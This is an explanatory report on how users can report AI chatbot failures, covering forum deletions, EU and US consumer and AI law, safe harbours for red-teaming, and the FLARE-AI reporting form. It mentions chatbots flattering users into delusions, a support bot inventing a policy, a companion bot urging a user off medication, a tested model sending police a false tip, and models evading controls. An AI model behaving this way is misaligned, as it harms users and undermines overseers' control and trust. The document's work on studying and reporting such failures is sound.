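Deleting posts is more likely to hide a fault when a product has few users. Suppose one user in 100 encounters a fault, and one in 100 of those writes about it publicly. A product with 100 million users would produce about 10,000 posts, and deleting a few hundred would not hide the fault. A product with 5,000 users would produce an average of half a post, or about a 40% chance that anyone posts at all. If someone does post and a moderator deletes the post, there will probably never be another. Few products of that size have an independent community, so a user who wants to compare experiences may have only the deployer's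 own forum.

Children often have no public forum where they can report a chatbot's failures, because Reddit, Discord and Roblox's developer forum don't allow users under 13. A child may also not realise that a chatbot's answer was wrong, or may keep quiet for fear of losing the app. An adult can report the failure for the child, but only after finding out about it, and may have no evidence if the app didn't save the conversation.

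Users of companion apps post some of their complaints in places the deployer doesn't control. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) studied negative app-store reviews of one chatbot and found that ratings varied from version to version. Reviewers complained about filters, advertisements, login problems and failing memory, and often compared the new version with an older one. A smaller group wrote about overuse, dependency or effects on mental health. Users can make such comparisons when an update changes a character they know, but not when a chatbot has encouraged their isolation from the start, because they never knew a better version.

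Dai and colleagues found a similar difference on r/ChatGPT, where 6.6% of posts about companionship mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts and 1.0% of those about therapy. The people using ChatGPT for therapy may have been getting good help, and a fifth of their posts described positive effects. But someone in distress is also badly placed to judge whether the help is good, and proving that it was bad could mean publishing their most private conversations.

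The people whom r/accelerate banned were announcing what they thought were discoveries, not trying to report a failure. It took moderators or relatives to recognise that something had gone wrong. If someone in that state lives alone and tells only the chatbot, moderators have no post to remove and nobody else is there to write one.

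## What are users allowed to disclose, and what rights have been proposed?

A user who notices an AI failure may want four legal rights: to keep a report up on the company's forum, to describe the failure elsewhere, to obtain the records that prove it, and to report it without being punished. A user can have one of these rights without the others. In the United States, for example, a company can usually delete a customer's complaint from its own forum, but its standard terms generally can't stop the customer from posting the same complaint on Reddit.

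### Keeping a post up on the company's forum

American law gives users almost no right to keep a post up. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of posts for its feed as the network's own protected expression. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is best known for shielding websites from lawsuits over what their users write, but courts have also relied on it to dismiss suits by people whose posts a website removed. A user may be able to enforce a specific promise, such as a written commitment never to delete bug reports, although courts disagree about when Section 230 blocks such claims.

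The European Union's Digital Services Act can require a host to explain why it removed a post, but it doesn't guarantee that the post stays up. Under Article 17, a host that removes or hides a post for breaking its rules must tell the author which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets the author take the dispute to a certified outside body, which can't force the platform to restore the post.

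Article 17 covers restrictions on a post's visibility, so it applies to unlisting as well as deletion. It probably doesn't apply to locking a thread, because everyone can still read the report.

Legislators wrote the Act mainly for social networks and online marketplaces, so how it applies to a company's support forum is less clear. A deployer that runs its own forum is a host because it stores posts at its users' request, and Article 17 applies to hosts of any size that serve people in the EU. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread posts to the public. The Act exempts minor features that can't technically work without a larger service, such as the comment section of an online newspaper. A forum with its own address and login would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption, although a company could argue that a free support forum isn't the kind of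 service the Act regulates.

Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets don't have to follow Articles 20 and 21. A start-up of this size that deletes a failure report from its forum must therefore explain the deletion to the person who posted it, but doesn't have to offer an appeal.

When a deployer runs a community on Discord or Reddit, the platform is the host and the deployer is just another user with moderating powers. The Act defines content moderation as something the provider does, so the three articles probably don't apply when a deployer's employee removes a post under a server's own rules. If the employee deleted the same report from the company's forum and its Discord server, the author would probably be entitled to an explanation only for the forum deletion. OpenAI's automatic reply therefore directed a user from the forum to a place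 where they would probably have fewer rights. X itself hosts complaints about Grok, so all three articles apply when it removes one.

Users have enforced these duties in court. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had breached Article 17 by limiting the visibility of Dutch legal researcher Danny Mekić's account without properly telling him why.

Platforms above the size limit must also send their reasons for removals to a public database run by the European Commission. Outsiders can use it to count removals by platform and type of rule, but it doesn't contain the removed posts, so they can't tell how many were failure reports.

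### Criticising the product elsewhere

A *gag clause* is a contract term that forbids or penalises a customer's public criticism or disclosure. The US *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* voids most gag clauses in consumer contracts. It applies to standardised contracts that customers have no real chance to negotiate. It protects a customer's review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of a product, which is broad enough to include most failure reports. A company can't forbid these, penalise them or make customers sign over the rights to what they wrote. Offering a contract with such a term is also illegal, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state authorities can sue.

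The Act has gaps. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, online terms of service may count as standardised contracts, but contracts between businesses probably don't. An engineer who uses a coding assistant under an employer's contract may therefore be unprotected. The Act may not cover free accounts either, because it concerns terms that a company uses in selling or leasing something. Companies can still forbid customers to disclose trade secrets.

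Suppose a paying customer writes on a chatbot company's forum that the chatbot invents legal cases, and a moderator deletes the post. The deletion alone doesn't break the Act, because the Act is about contract terms. The customer's main protection is the freedom to repeat the report on Reddit.

It is less clear whether the company can rely on a term that lets it remove any post for any reason. Congress preserved a company's right to remove reviews from its own site if they are, for example, abusive, unrelated to its products or "clearly false or misleading". An accurate, polite report about invented cases is none of these, so a lawyer could argue that a term allowing the company to remove it restricts the customer's ability to review the product. *Don't Like Negative Reviews*, a note from another law firm, Kelley Drye, advises companies to look closely at such terms and how they apply them.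 The company would answer that the customer can still post elsewhere, and that Section 230 and the First Amendment protect its choice of what to host.

The FTC's 2024 rule on consumer reviews prohibits other kinds of suppression. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to businesses, reproduces the rule's text. The rule bars anyone from using groundless legal threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to prevent or remove a review. It also bars a business from giving the false impression that it displays most or all of the reviews it received when it has withheld some for being negative. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

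This rule probably wouldn't help the chatbot customer. It covers only evaluations on a site that is at least partly dedicated to collecting and displaying them. A product page with star ratings qualifies. A forum for questions and bug reports probably doesn't, though a section labelled "feedback" might. Even on a review page, a company can apply criteria that treat praise and complaints alike. OpenAI's exclusion of posts about the ChatGPT app would meet that condition if moderators enforced it evenly.

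Customers can't sue under the rule themselves, according to guidance from FTC staff. The staff also say that putting five-star reviews at the top doesn't break the rule, but making negative reviews hard to find could break the FTC's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. That ban looks like a better basis than the rule for a case about unlisting, since an unlisted post is still on the site.

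### Tesla's agreement with its testers

Gag clauses can do the most damage when everyone with access to a product has had to accept one. In October 2020 Tesla released driving software that it calls Full Self-Driving to a limited number of employees and customers, who used it on public roads. In September 2021 the news site Motherboard revealed that the testers were under a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement reportedly limited whom they could talk to about the software and what they could share that showed it in a bad light.

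The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, relies on drivers' reports to find defects. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any agreement that might dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was "unacceptable". It added that limits on public sharing made it harder to obtain safety information. By that reasoning, such limits can hinder the regulator even if testers remain free to contact it. NHTSA ordered Tesla to hand over the agreements by 1 November and to say whether ordinary owners had to accept similar terms to use Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Failing to answer could have cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day.

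NHTSA's order came too late to have caused Tesla to drop the agreement. On 11 October, the day before NHTSA wrote, Elon Musk, who had already said he wasn't sure why the agreement existed, seemed to confirm that the latest version of the software came without it, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage*. Press coverage is a more likely cause.

Many testers had ignored the agreement. Jalopnik reported that videos of the software performing badly were easy to find and that Tesla hadn't had them taken down from YouTube. But nobody can count the testers who honored the agreement and kept quiet.

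OpenAI requires a non-disclosure agreement from everyone it accepts into its "bio bug bounty", a programme for finding ways past its models' safeguards against biological misuse. This secrecy is easier to justify than in Tesla's case, because a working method could help someone make a weapon.

### Getting the evidence

Users who are free to report a chatbot's failure may still have no proof of it. ChatGPT and several other chatbots let users download their conversations, but each company decides what the file includes, and the file is easy to alter. A public link to the conversation on the chatbot's site is more convincing, but it usually stops working if the user deletes the conversation.

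Users in the EU have a legal right to many of these records. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month, and the first copy is free. A conversation with a chatbot will usually contain such data. In a companion case to the one about his hidden account, Mekić also won a ruling that X had not properly answered his data request.

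People in the EU don't have to say why they want their data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. A user who wants a transcript to prove that a chatbot gave dangerous advice is in a similar position. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The change could affect users who want to document a failure, depending on how courts interpreted "abuse".

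Article 15 may also cover useful records that an export tool leaves out. For example, the Character.AI users who complained in 2024 couldn't tell whether they had been in a test. A record that someone was in a test is information about that person, as is a log of which model answered them on a given day, so a European user could reasonably ask for either. The argument is much weaker for a system prompt that is the same for everyone, and companies can object that some records would reveal trade secrets.

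California and some other US states have similar access laws, but many Americans have to rely on whatever export tool the company provides.

Closing an account can destroy evidence of an AI failure. OpenAI says it deletes most of a user's data within 30 days of the user deleting their account. A ban can also cut someone off from their conversations without warning. In the EU, a banned user can still request their data under Article 15 of the GDPR, because the right depends on whether the company holds the data, not on whether the person has an account. But the user may have to prove their identity, and Article 15 doesn't require the company to keep data in case they ask. The GDPR also doesn't cover dead people's data, so parents who want to know what a chatbot told a child who has died may depend on national law, a court order or access to the child's phone.

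### Account bans and the terms of service

An AI company can punish a critic by closing their account. Someone who uses a coding assistant at work, or who has talked to the same AI companion for a year, may lose much more from this than from a forum ban.

US consumer law offers some protection. A contract term that threatened to close customers' accounts for criticising the product would probably count as a penalty under the Consumer Review Fairness Act and be void. But many companies reserve a general right to close accounts, and a user would find it hard to prove that criticism was the real reason. If a company threatened to close an account unless the user withdrew a review, the FTC might treat that as intimidation, although the examples its staff give, such as stalking and sexual harassment, are more extreme.

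People who look for failures on purpose take a bigger risk, because the search itself may break the rules. A researcher who asks a chatbot for self-harm instructions to see whether it refuses may be violating its terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined seven AI companies' policies and found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

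The paper leaves out most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how common they were. The case it does describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, and in such cases the lost subscriptions soon add up to hundreds of dollars. The paper's account of how researchers respond to the rules comes from people who went ahead with such work, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely.

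### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue them under anti-hacking law, copyright law or its own terms. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and to reinstate any that it suspends by mistake. To prevent the company from being the sole judge of good faith, universities or other trusted organisations could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal afterwards.

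A malicious user caught extracting dangerous material could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on whether the person had obeyed the law, avoided harming others and promptly reported what they found. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the evidence, but a weaker one for suspensions, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone who seems to be building a weapon. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling malicious users from genuine researchers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour.

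Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models, though without an explicit legal promise, and Anthropic began paying for new ways around its safeguards in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes these as exceptions and reports that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

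In January HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security holes to companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. It covers tests of unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. The terms HackerOne describes meet one of Longpre and colleagues' main demands, because a company can't decide alone what counts as good faith. A company also can't withdraw the protection retroactively. But companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default for new programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over research on their systems, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

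Two months later OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that pays for reports of safety problems even if they aren't security holes. One example is hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, though the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Allan Brooks's report of his delusional conversations with ChatGPT described direct harm, but few users could tell OpenAI how to stop a model from flattering people. Reports like his might therefore earn nothing, though users could still send them to support.

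Safe harbours suit researchers better than ordinary users, partly because they usually come with a period of secrecy. Longpre and colleagues propose that testers keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Anthropic's policy on security flaws supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. Waiting makes sense if criminals could exploit a flaw before the company fixes it, but it makes little sense for a fault that is already affecting every user. If Stella Laurenzo had reported Claude Code's decline privately on 2 April 2026 and waited 90 days, her analysis would have appeared on 1 July, more than two months after Anthropic published its explanation. Until then, other users would have had no detailed report to compare with their own experience.

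Whistleblower laws rarely help users either, because they mostly protect workers. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, and California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers. A customer who loses an account for warning a regulator usually has no claim under such laws, though an engineer fired for the same warning may have one.

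### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2025 attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI's owner and xAI, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. The Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. Five of the requests would affect how failures become known:

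| Request | Possible benefit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary figures | Outsiders could see whether complaints continue after a fix | A ticket in the wrong category won't be counted |
| Log incidents and corrections publicly | Researchers would depend less on forum posts | The company decides what counts as an incident |
| Notify users who received potentially harmful answers | People who believed a chatbot's flattery could learn that it was a fault | The company has to search private conversations |
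| Offer complaint channels, including anonymous ones, and check that they work | People who fear losing their account could still report | Staff can't easily verify anonymous complaints |
| Let outsiders test models before release and publish without the company's approval | The public could hear of a fault before the product reaches them | Testers might publish something dangerous |

None of these requests would require a company to keep a complaint on its forum or leave a critic's account open. The letter mentions protection from retaliation for outside evaluators, and other protections for employees and contractors, but offers users only the complaint channels. The letter is not a law, but the Attorneys General warned that failing to add safeguards might violate existing state laws, such as those on defective products and deceptive practices. The subpoena to OpenAI followed in June 2026.

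Other proposals focus on researchers. Klyman and colleagues want legislators to require safe harbours if companies don't adopt them voluntarily. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend combining safe harbours with standard report forms, because the same flaw can affect several companies' models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators and whether they summarise the feedback users send them. A low score may embarrass a company, but the index gives users no enforceable rights.

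### Objections to stronger rights

A right to keep a failure report on the company's own forum would force the company to host speech it didn't want. After *Moody v. NetChoice*, an American law creating that right would probably fail. The decision concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited what large social networks could remove and made them explain their removals. Appeals courts disagreed about whether the states could require the explanations, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back without settling that question.

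A law that required companies to send users a copy of any post they remove, with a reason, would have a better chance than one that required them to leave the post up. It might help AI failures become known almost as well, because users who know their report was removed and still have the text can publish it elsewhere.

Explanations would also help spammers, who could learn from them what gets past the moderators. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial posts in large volumes, which covers ordinary spam but not complaints planted by a rival.

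The work involved depends on the company. Publishing complaint figures would be fairly easy for OpenAI, whose software already sorts its support tickets, but a start-up might have to sort them by hand. Moderators could choose a removal reason from a short menu in seconds. Exempting small firms from such duties would spare them the work, but a deleted report is most likely to have been the only one about a problem when the product is small.

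Stronger rights to evidence could endanger the users they are meant to help, because a company that hands over chat logs on request might send them to an abusive partner who has the user's password. Stricter identity checks would reduce that risk, but would make the logs harder to obtain for people who signed up under a false name so that their chats couldn't be traced to them.

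## Can independent reporting channels close the gap?

A user who is free to describe a failure still needs somewhere to report it. An *independent reporting channel* collects reports of AI failures and is run by someone other than the deployer, so the deployer's moderators can't delete the reports. Volunteers, universities and governments already run several. Most of them suit security researchers or AI companies, and few accept reports of chatbot failures that haven't injured anyone.

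### What the existing forms accept

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight share reports with other organisations. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. The table shows six of the 12 systems.

| Form | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Shares reports? | Route to publication? | Fields |
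|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Safety incidents | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, on the bug-hunting site Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| CERT Coordination Center, a university security team | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
| MITRE, a US non-profit | All incidents | No | Yes | No | 53 |
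| AI Incident Database | All incidents and hazards | Yes | No | Yes | 19 |

An ordinary ChatGPT user is most likely to come across the "Report Content" form, which has none of the three features and collects fewer kinds of information than any other form in the survey. A report made through it is in effect a support ticket. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form does offer sharing and publication, but it is for security vulnerabilities, so someone who became delusional because of ChatGPT's flattering responses couldn't use it to report what happened.

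The AI Incident Database is the only one of the 12 that accepts every kind of incident, allows anonymity and publishes the result. But its entries rest on accounts already published elsewhere, mostly in the news. A user who described an incident publicly only in a forum post that was later deleted has no source to link to. The database doesn't require outside coverage for "variants", which are cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as a listed incident. It would therefore be easier for a second customer misled by Cursor's support bot to add a report than it would have been for the first to create the entry.

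Splitting reports among many channels can hide a failure pattern much as deleting them does. In the earlier example of ten reports a week about one fault, a reader who saw them all had a 97% chance of noticing the pattern. If users spread the ten evenly over five channels that don't share reports, each channel receives an average of two, and someone who reads just that channel has a 5% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of the five readers notices is about 24%.

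### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is meant to reduce this scattering by sending one report to many recipients. It builds on a proposal in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) for standard flaw reports and a central body to pass them to every affected company. The form has eight steps, which come down to four stages:

1. **Screening.** The user answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse material of children. A yes to the last question ends the report and brings up advice on which authorities to contact, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.
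2. **Sorting.** The first two answers place the report in one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The user then sees only the questions that matter for that type.
3. **Details.** Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough user can fill in up to 30. Once the user names the product, the software brings up the company's own policies, so that the user can check whether the product has broken one. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the fault, evidence files and any plan to publish.
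4. **Sending.** The software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read. The user downloads it, looks over a suggested list of developers, security bodies and databases, and decides which of them should get it.

Allan Brooks could have answered yes to the first question and no to the other two. His account would then have arrived as a report of a real-world incident with psychological harm. When he emailed OpenAI, its support took his message for a question about personalisation.

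FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports. This protects users, because there is no store that someone could leak or delete, but it also leaves FLARE-AI without a public list where users can look for others with the same problem. Users depend on a recipient, such as an incident database, to publish their reports.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the system, which was released on 1 July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The system connects to the CERT Coordination Center, whose specialists review each report and contact affected companies if they think it warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard label for a known security hole. This works well for reporting a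 hidden instruction that hijacks several companies' AI agents, but it is less clear what a security team would do with a report that a chatbot agrees with everything.

Neither the paper nor the launch announcement gives the number of reports received or faults fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave the system's effect on reporting rates to future research. Their evidence so far comes from consultations with 49 experts, including sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. These researchers found some terms ambiguous and needed an "unknown" option that wasn't there, and the team then fixed both problems. Ordinary users will probably have more difficulty, since they often can't tell which model is behind a product.

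None of the survey's categories covers whether moderators removed an earlier public report. An extra field for this would, over time, give researchers a dated record of alleged removals across many companies.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two relevant reporting routes, one for companies and one for everybody else. The Act calls a company that sells an AI system under its own name, such as Cursor, a "provider". It calls an organisation that uses such a system, such as an employer or a hospital, a "deployer".

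Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, but usually not ordinary chatbots or companion apps.

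The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but so far it has had little practical effect. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Separately, Article 55 already requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

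A user can't file a report under either article, though a user's account can lead to one. If a company's staff read a forum post about a death, the company arguably knows of the incident from then on, and deleting the post wouldn't pause the reporting deadline.

Article 85 lets any person complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It too has applied since August, because the amendment postponed only parts of the rules on high-risk systems, as the amended timetable in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms. The complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, so bad advice or an invented fact is not enough. Three kinds of chatbot failure might qualify:

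- **A bot that passes for a person.** Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. A European customer could have complained today about Cursor's "Sam", though not about the policy that Sam invented.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation, or by exploiting their age or disability, and cause significant harm. A companion app that pressed a lonely teenager not to leave might fall under this ban, but the user would have a lot to prove.
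- **Sexual images of real people.** Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce such images without consent if their makers lack reasonable safeguards, including measures to correct "observed or reported misuse".

The last of these gives user reports unusual legal weight. A company that deleted complaints about fake nudes and changed nothing would find it harder to argue that it had corrected reported misuse.

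Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, the AI Office supervises most products whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. It can open an investigation after an Article 85 complaint and order a company to retain documents, which could include a moderation log if the log bore on a suspected breach. National authorities handle most products built on someone else's model. An authority must take complaints into account, but the person who complained has no right to a decision. The AI Office must, however, answer within four months when a national authority refers a case to it.

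### California and Washington

Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, developers and members of the public have been able to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) since January 2026. They can do so confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it arose from a company's internal use of a model.

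Most user complaints fall far below the reporting threshold in California's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

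Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Brooks's three weeks of delusion would have qualified as a reportable incident. Even a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would count only if "loss of control" covered a product that answered roughly as it was trained to, which seems too broad a reading. Large developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, but only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to McGuireWoods (2025), so other users won't see individual reports.

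Federal channels are newer and intended for developers. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for what they call "super intelligence control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the practices and the events just before them, including a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police by a model that Anthropic was testing. The model sent the tip in July and Anthropic noticed in late September, but the police, who had the tip all along, didn't learn that it was an AI failure until early October.

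A bill before the US House of Representatives comes closer to what users need. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up voluntary reporting and a national database of AI flaws. Its definition of a flaw is almost the same as Longpre and colleagues' and requires neither malicious intent nor harm, so flattery would count. However, the text lists industry, universities, non-profits and public bodies as sources of reports and doesn't mention individual users. The sponsors' announcement, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross), describes a programme for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

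### Cars, drugs, household products and aircraft

For decades, other industries have let people report problems without going through the seller. American drivers can complain about a car to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, which publishes the complaints without names. In early February 2022, the Washington Post counted the complaints about Teslas braking hard for no reason and found 107 in three months, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks later, citing 354 complaints over nine months. Tesla couldn't remove any of the complaints, and the journalists didn't need its permission to count them.

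By early May NHTSA had 758 such complaints. The cars are unlikely to have become twice as faulty in under three months. News of the investigation probably prompted owners to report older incidents, so a count from an independent channel also rises with publicity.

An independent channel can also receive evidence of a defect and fail to act on it, as happened at the same regulator. Before General Motors recalled cars in 2014 for a faulty ignition switch, which could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, NHTSA had received more than 260 complaints over 11 years about GM cars that suddenly stalled. It had twice considered an investigation and decided against it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that one employee initially screened all complaints, about 330 a day, and passed on roughly one in ten. In an eight-hour day, that employee would have had less than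 a minute and a half for each complaint.

A few reports of side effects can be enough to reveal a problem. In 1999 US health officials suspended use of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, after the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage. Later studies confirmed the link, and the maker withdrew the vaccine. Fifteen reports were enough because doctors knew how rare the condition normally is at that age and which product each child had received. Chatbot users rarely know which version they were using, and there is no agreed figure for how often a chatbot gives terrible advice when it is working normally.

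The weakness of such systems is that most people never report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Even without moderators, that is a greater loss than in the example of a forum whose moderators delete 80% of reports.

SaferProducts.gov, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission runs, best protects reports from companies that object to them. The commission sends each report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it about ten working days later. The manufacturer can publish a reply or argue that the report is inaccurate, but it can't delete the report. It can also go to court, as one company did under a pseudonym to block a single report, and a judge ruled in that company's favour in 2012. The site covers physical products, so it would probably accept a report about a talking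 toy with a built-in chatbot but not one about a standalone app.

Aviation's confidential reporting scheme grew out of an incident that was reported only to the airline. In 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Washington misread an ambiguous instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA plane hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where crews and controllers can report such mistakes. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator, which pays for the scheme, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

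A candid incident report explains what failed and when staff knew, which helps prevent the next incident but also helps anyone who wants to sue. Hoefer identifies this as the problem the bargain solves. An AI company's engineers might report more freely under similar protection. Users risk their accounts or their privacy, so they need a different kind of protection, but the safe harbours companies offer are mainly for researchers.

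### Complaints about ChatGPT to the FTC

Americans can already complain about a chatbot to the FTC, the consumer protection agency, without meeting any threshold of harm. In October 2025 Wired published some of the complaints it had obtained through a public records request. By August of that year the agency had received about 200 that mentioned ChatGPT. Many were about ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but several people described delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis.

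In one complaint, made on 13 March 2025, a mother in Utah said that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She reported this more than six weeks before OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI couldn't delete her complaint, but the public only learned of it seven months later, after journalists asked.

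The FTC puts complaints in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search. The complaints can support an investigation, but the FTC doesn't verify them or resolve individual cases. One complaint among millions about scams and billing is unlikely to alert anyone. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to hand over information about their companion chatbots, though there is no proof that complaints like the mother's led to the order. A public, searchable list like NHTSA's would have let a researcher find her report in March.

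### A deleted post about a companion app

Suppose a woman uses a companion app from a small American company that rents its model from a larger developer. After an update, her character begins urging her to stop taking her antidepressants. She ignores the advice and posts a screenshot on the company's Discord server to ask whether others have seen this. A moderator deletes the post under a perhaps sensible rule against medical topics, but she still has the screenshot.

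| Where she could report | What she needs to supply | Who sees it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's support | Account details and a description | The company | Support treats it as a question about character settings |
| FLARE-AI | The product, the kind of failure and its effects | The recipients she selects | Her chosen recipients aren't connected yet, or she can't name the underlying model |
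| AI Incident Database | A link to a public account, or a listed incident that matches | Everyone, if the editors accept it | The only public account was the deleted post |
| FTC | A description and the company's name | Law enforcement agencies; the public only on request | Nobody connects it with similar complaints |
| California's portal | The date, a description and why it qualifies | State officials | It doesn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and nobody lost control of the model |
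| A national authority under Article 85, if she lives in the EU | The rule that the company has broken | The authority | Bad advice that she ignored probably breaks no rule |

FLARE-AI fits her case best, and it would class her report as a hazard because the failure hasn't yet harmed her. But the report may not reach the company she is complaining about. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers will find it harder to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. If she could name the model, the report might reach the larger developer that supplies it, which could then check whether other apps that rent the model have the same fault. The company's moderators probably couldn't check that.

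She can also take the file that FLARE-AI produces and post it in an independent community. It is a more complete account than most forum posts, and a public copy might give the AI Incident Database something to link to. Posting it would also let her try again to find out whether anyone else had the same experience, which was the purpose of the deleted post. She can't learn this from any of the six channels in the table.

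If she had stopped taking the drug and ended up in hospital, a lawyer or journalist would have been more interested, and in Europe the model's developer might have had to report a serious incident. The channels therefore work better after an injury than before one, even though an earlier report could prevent the injury.

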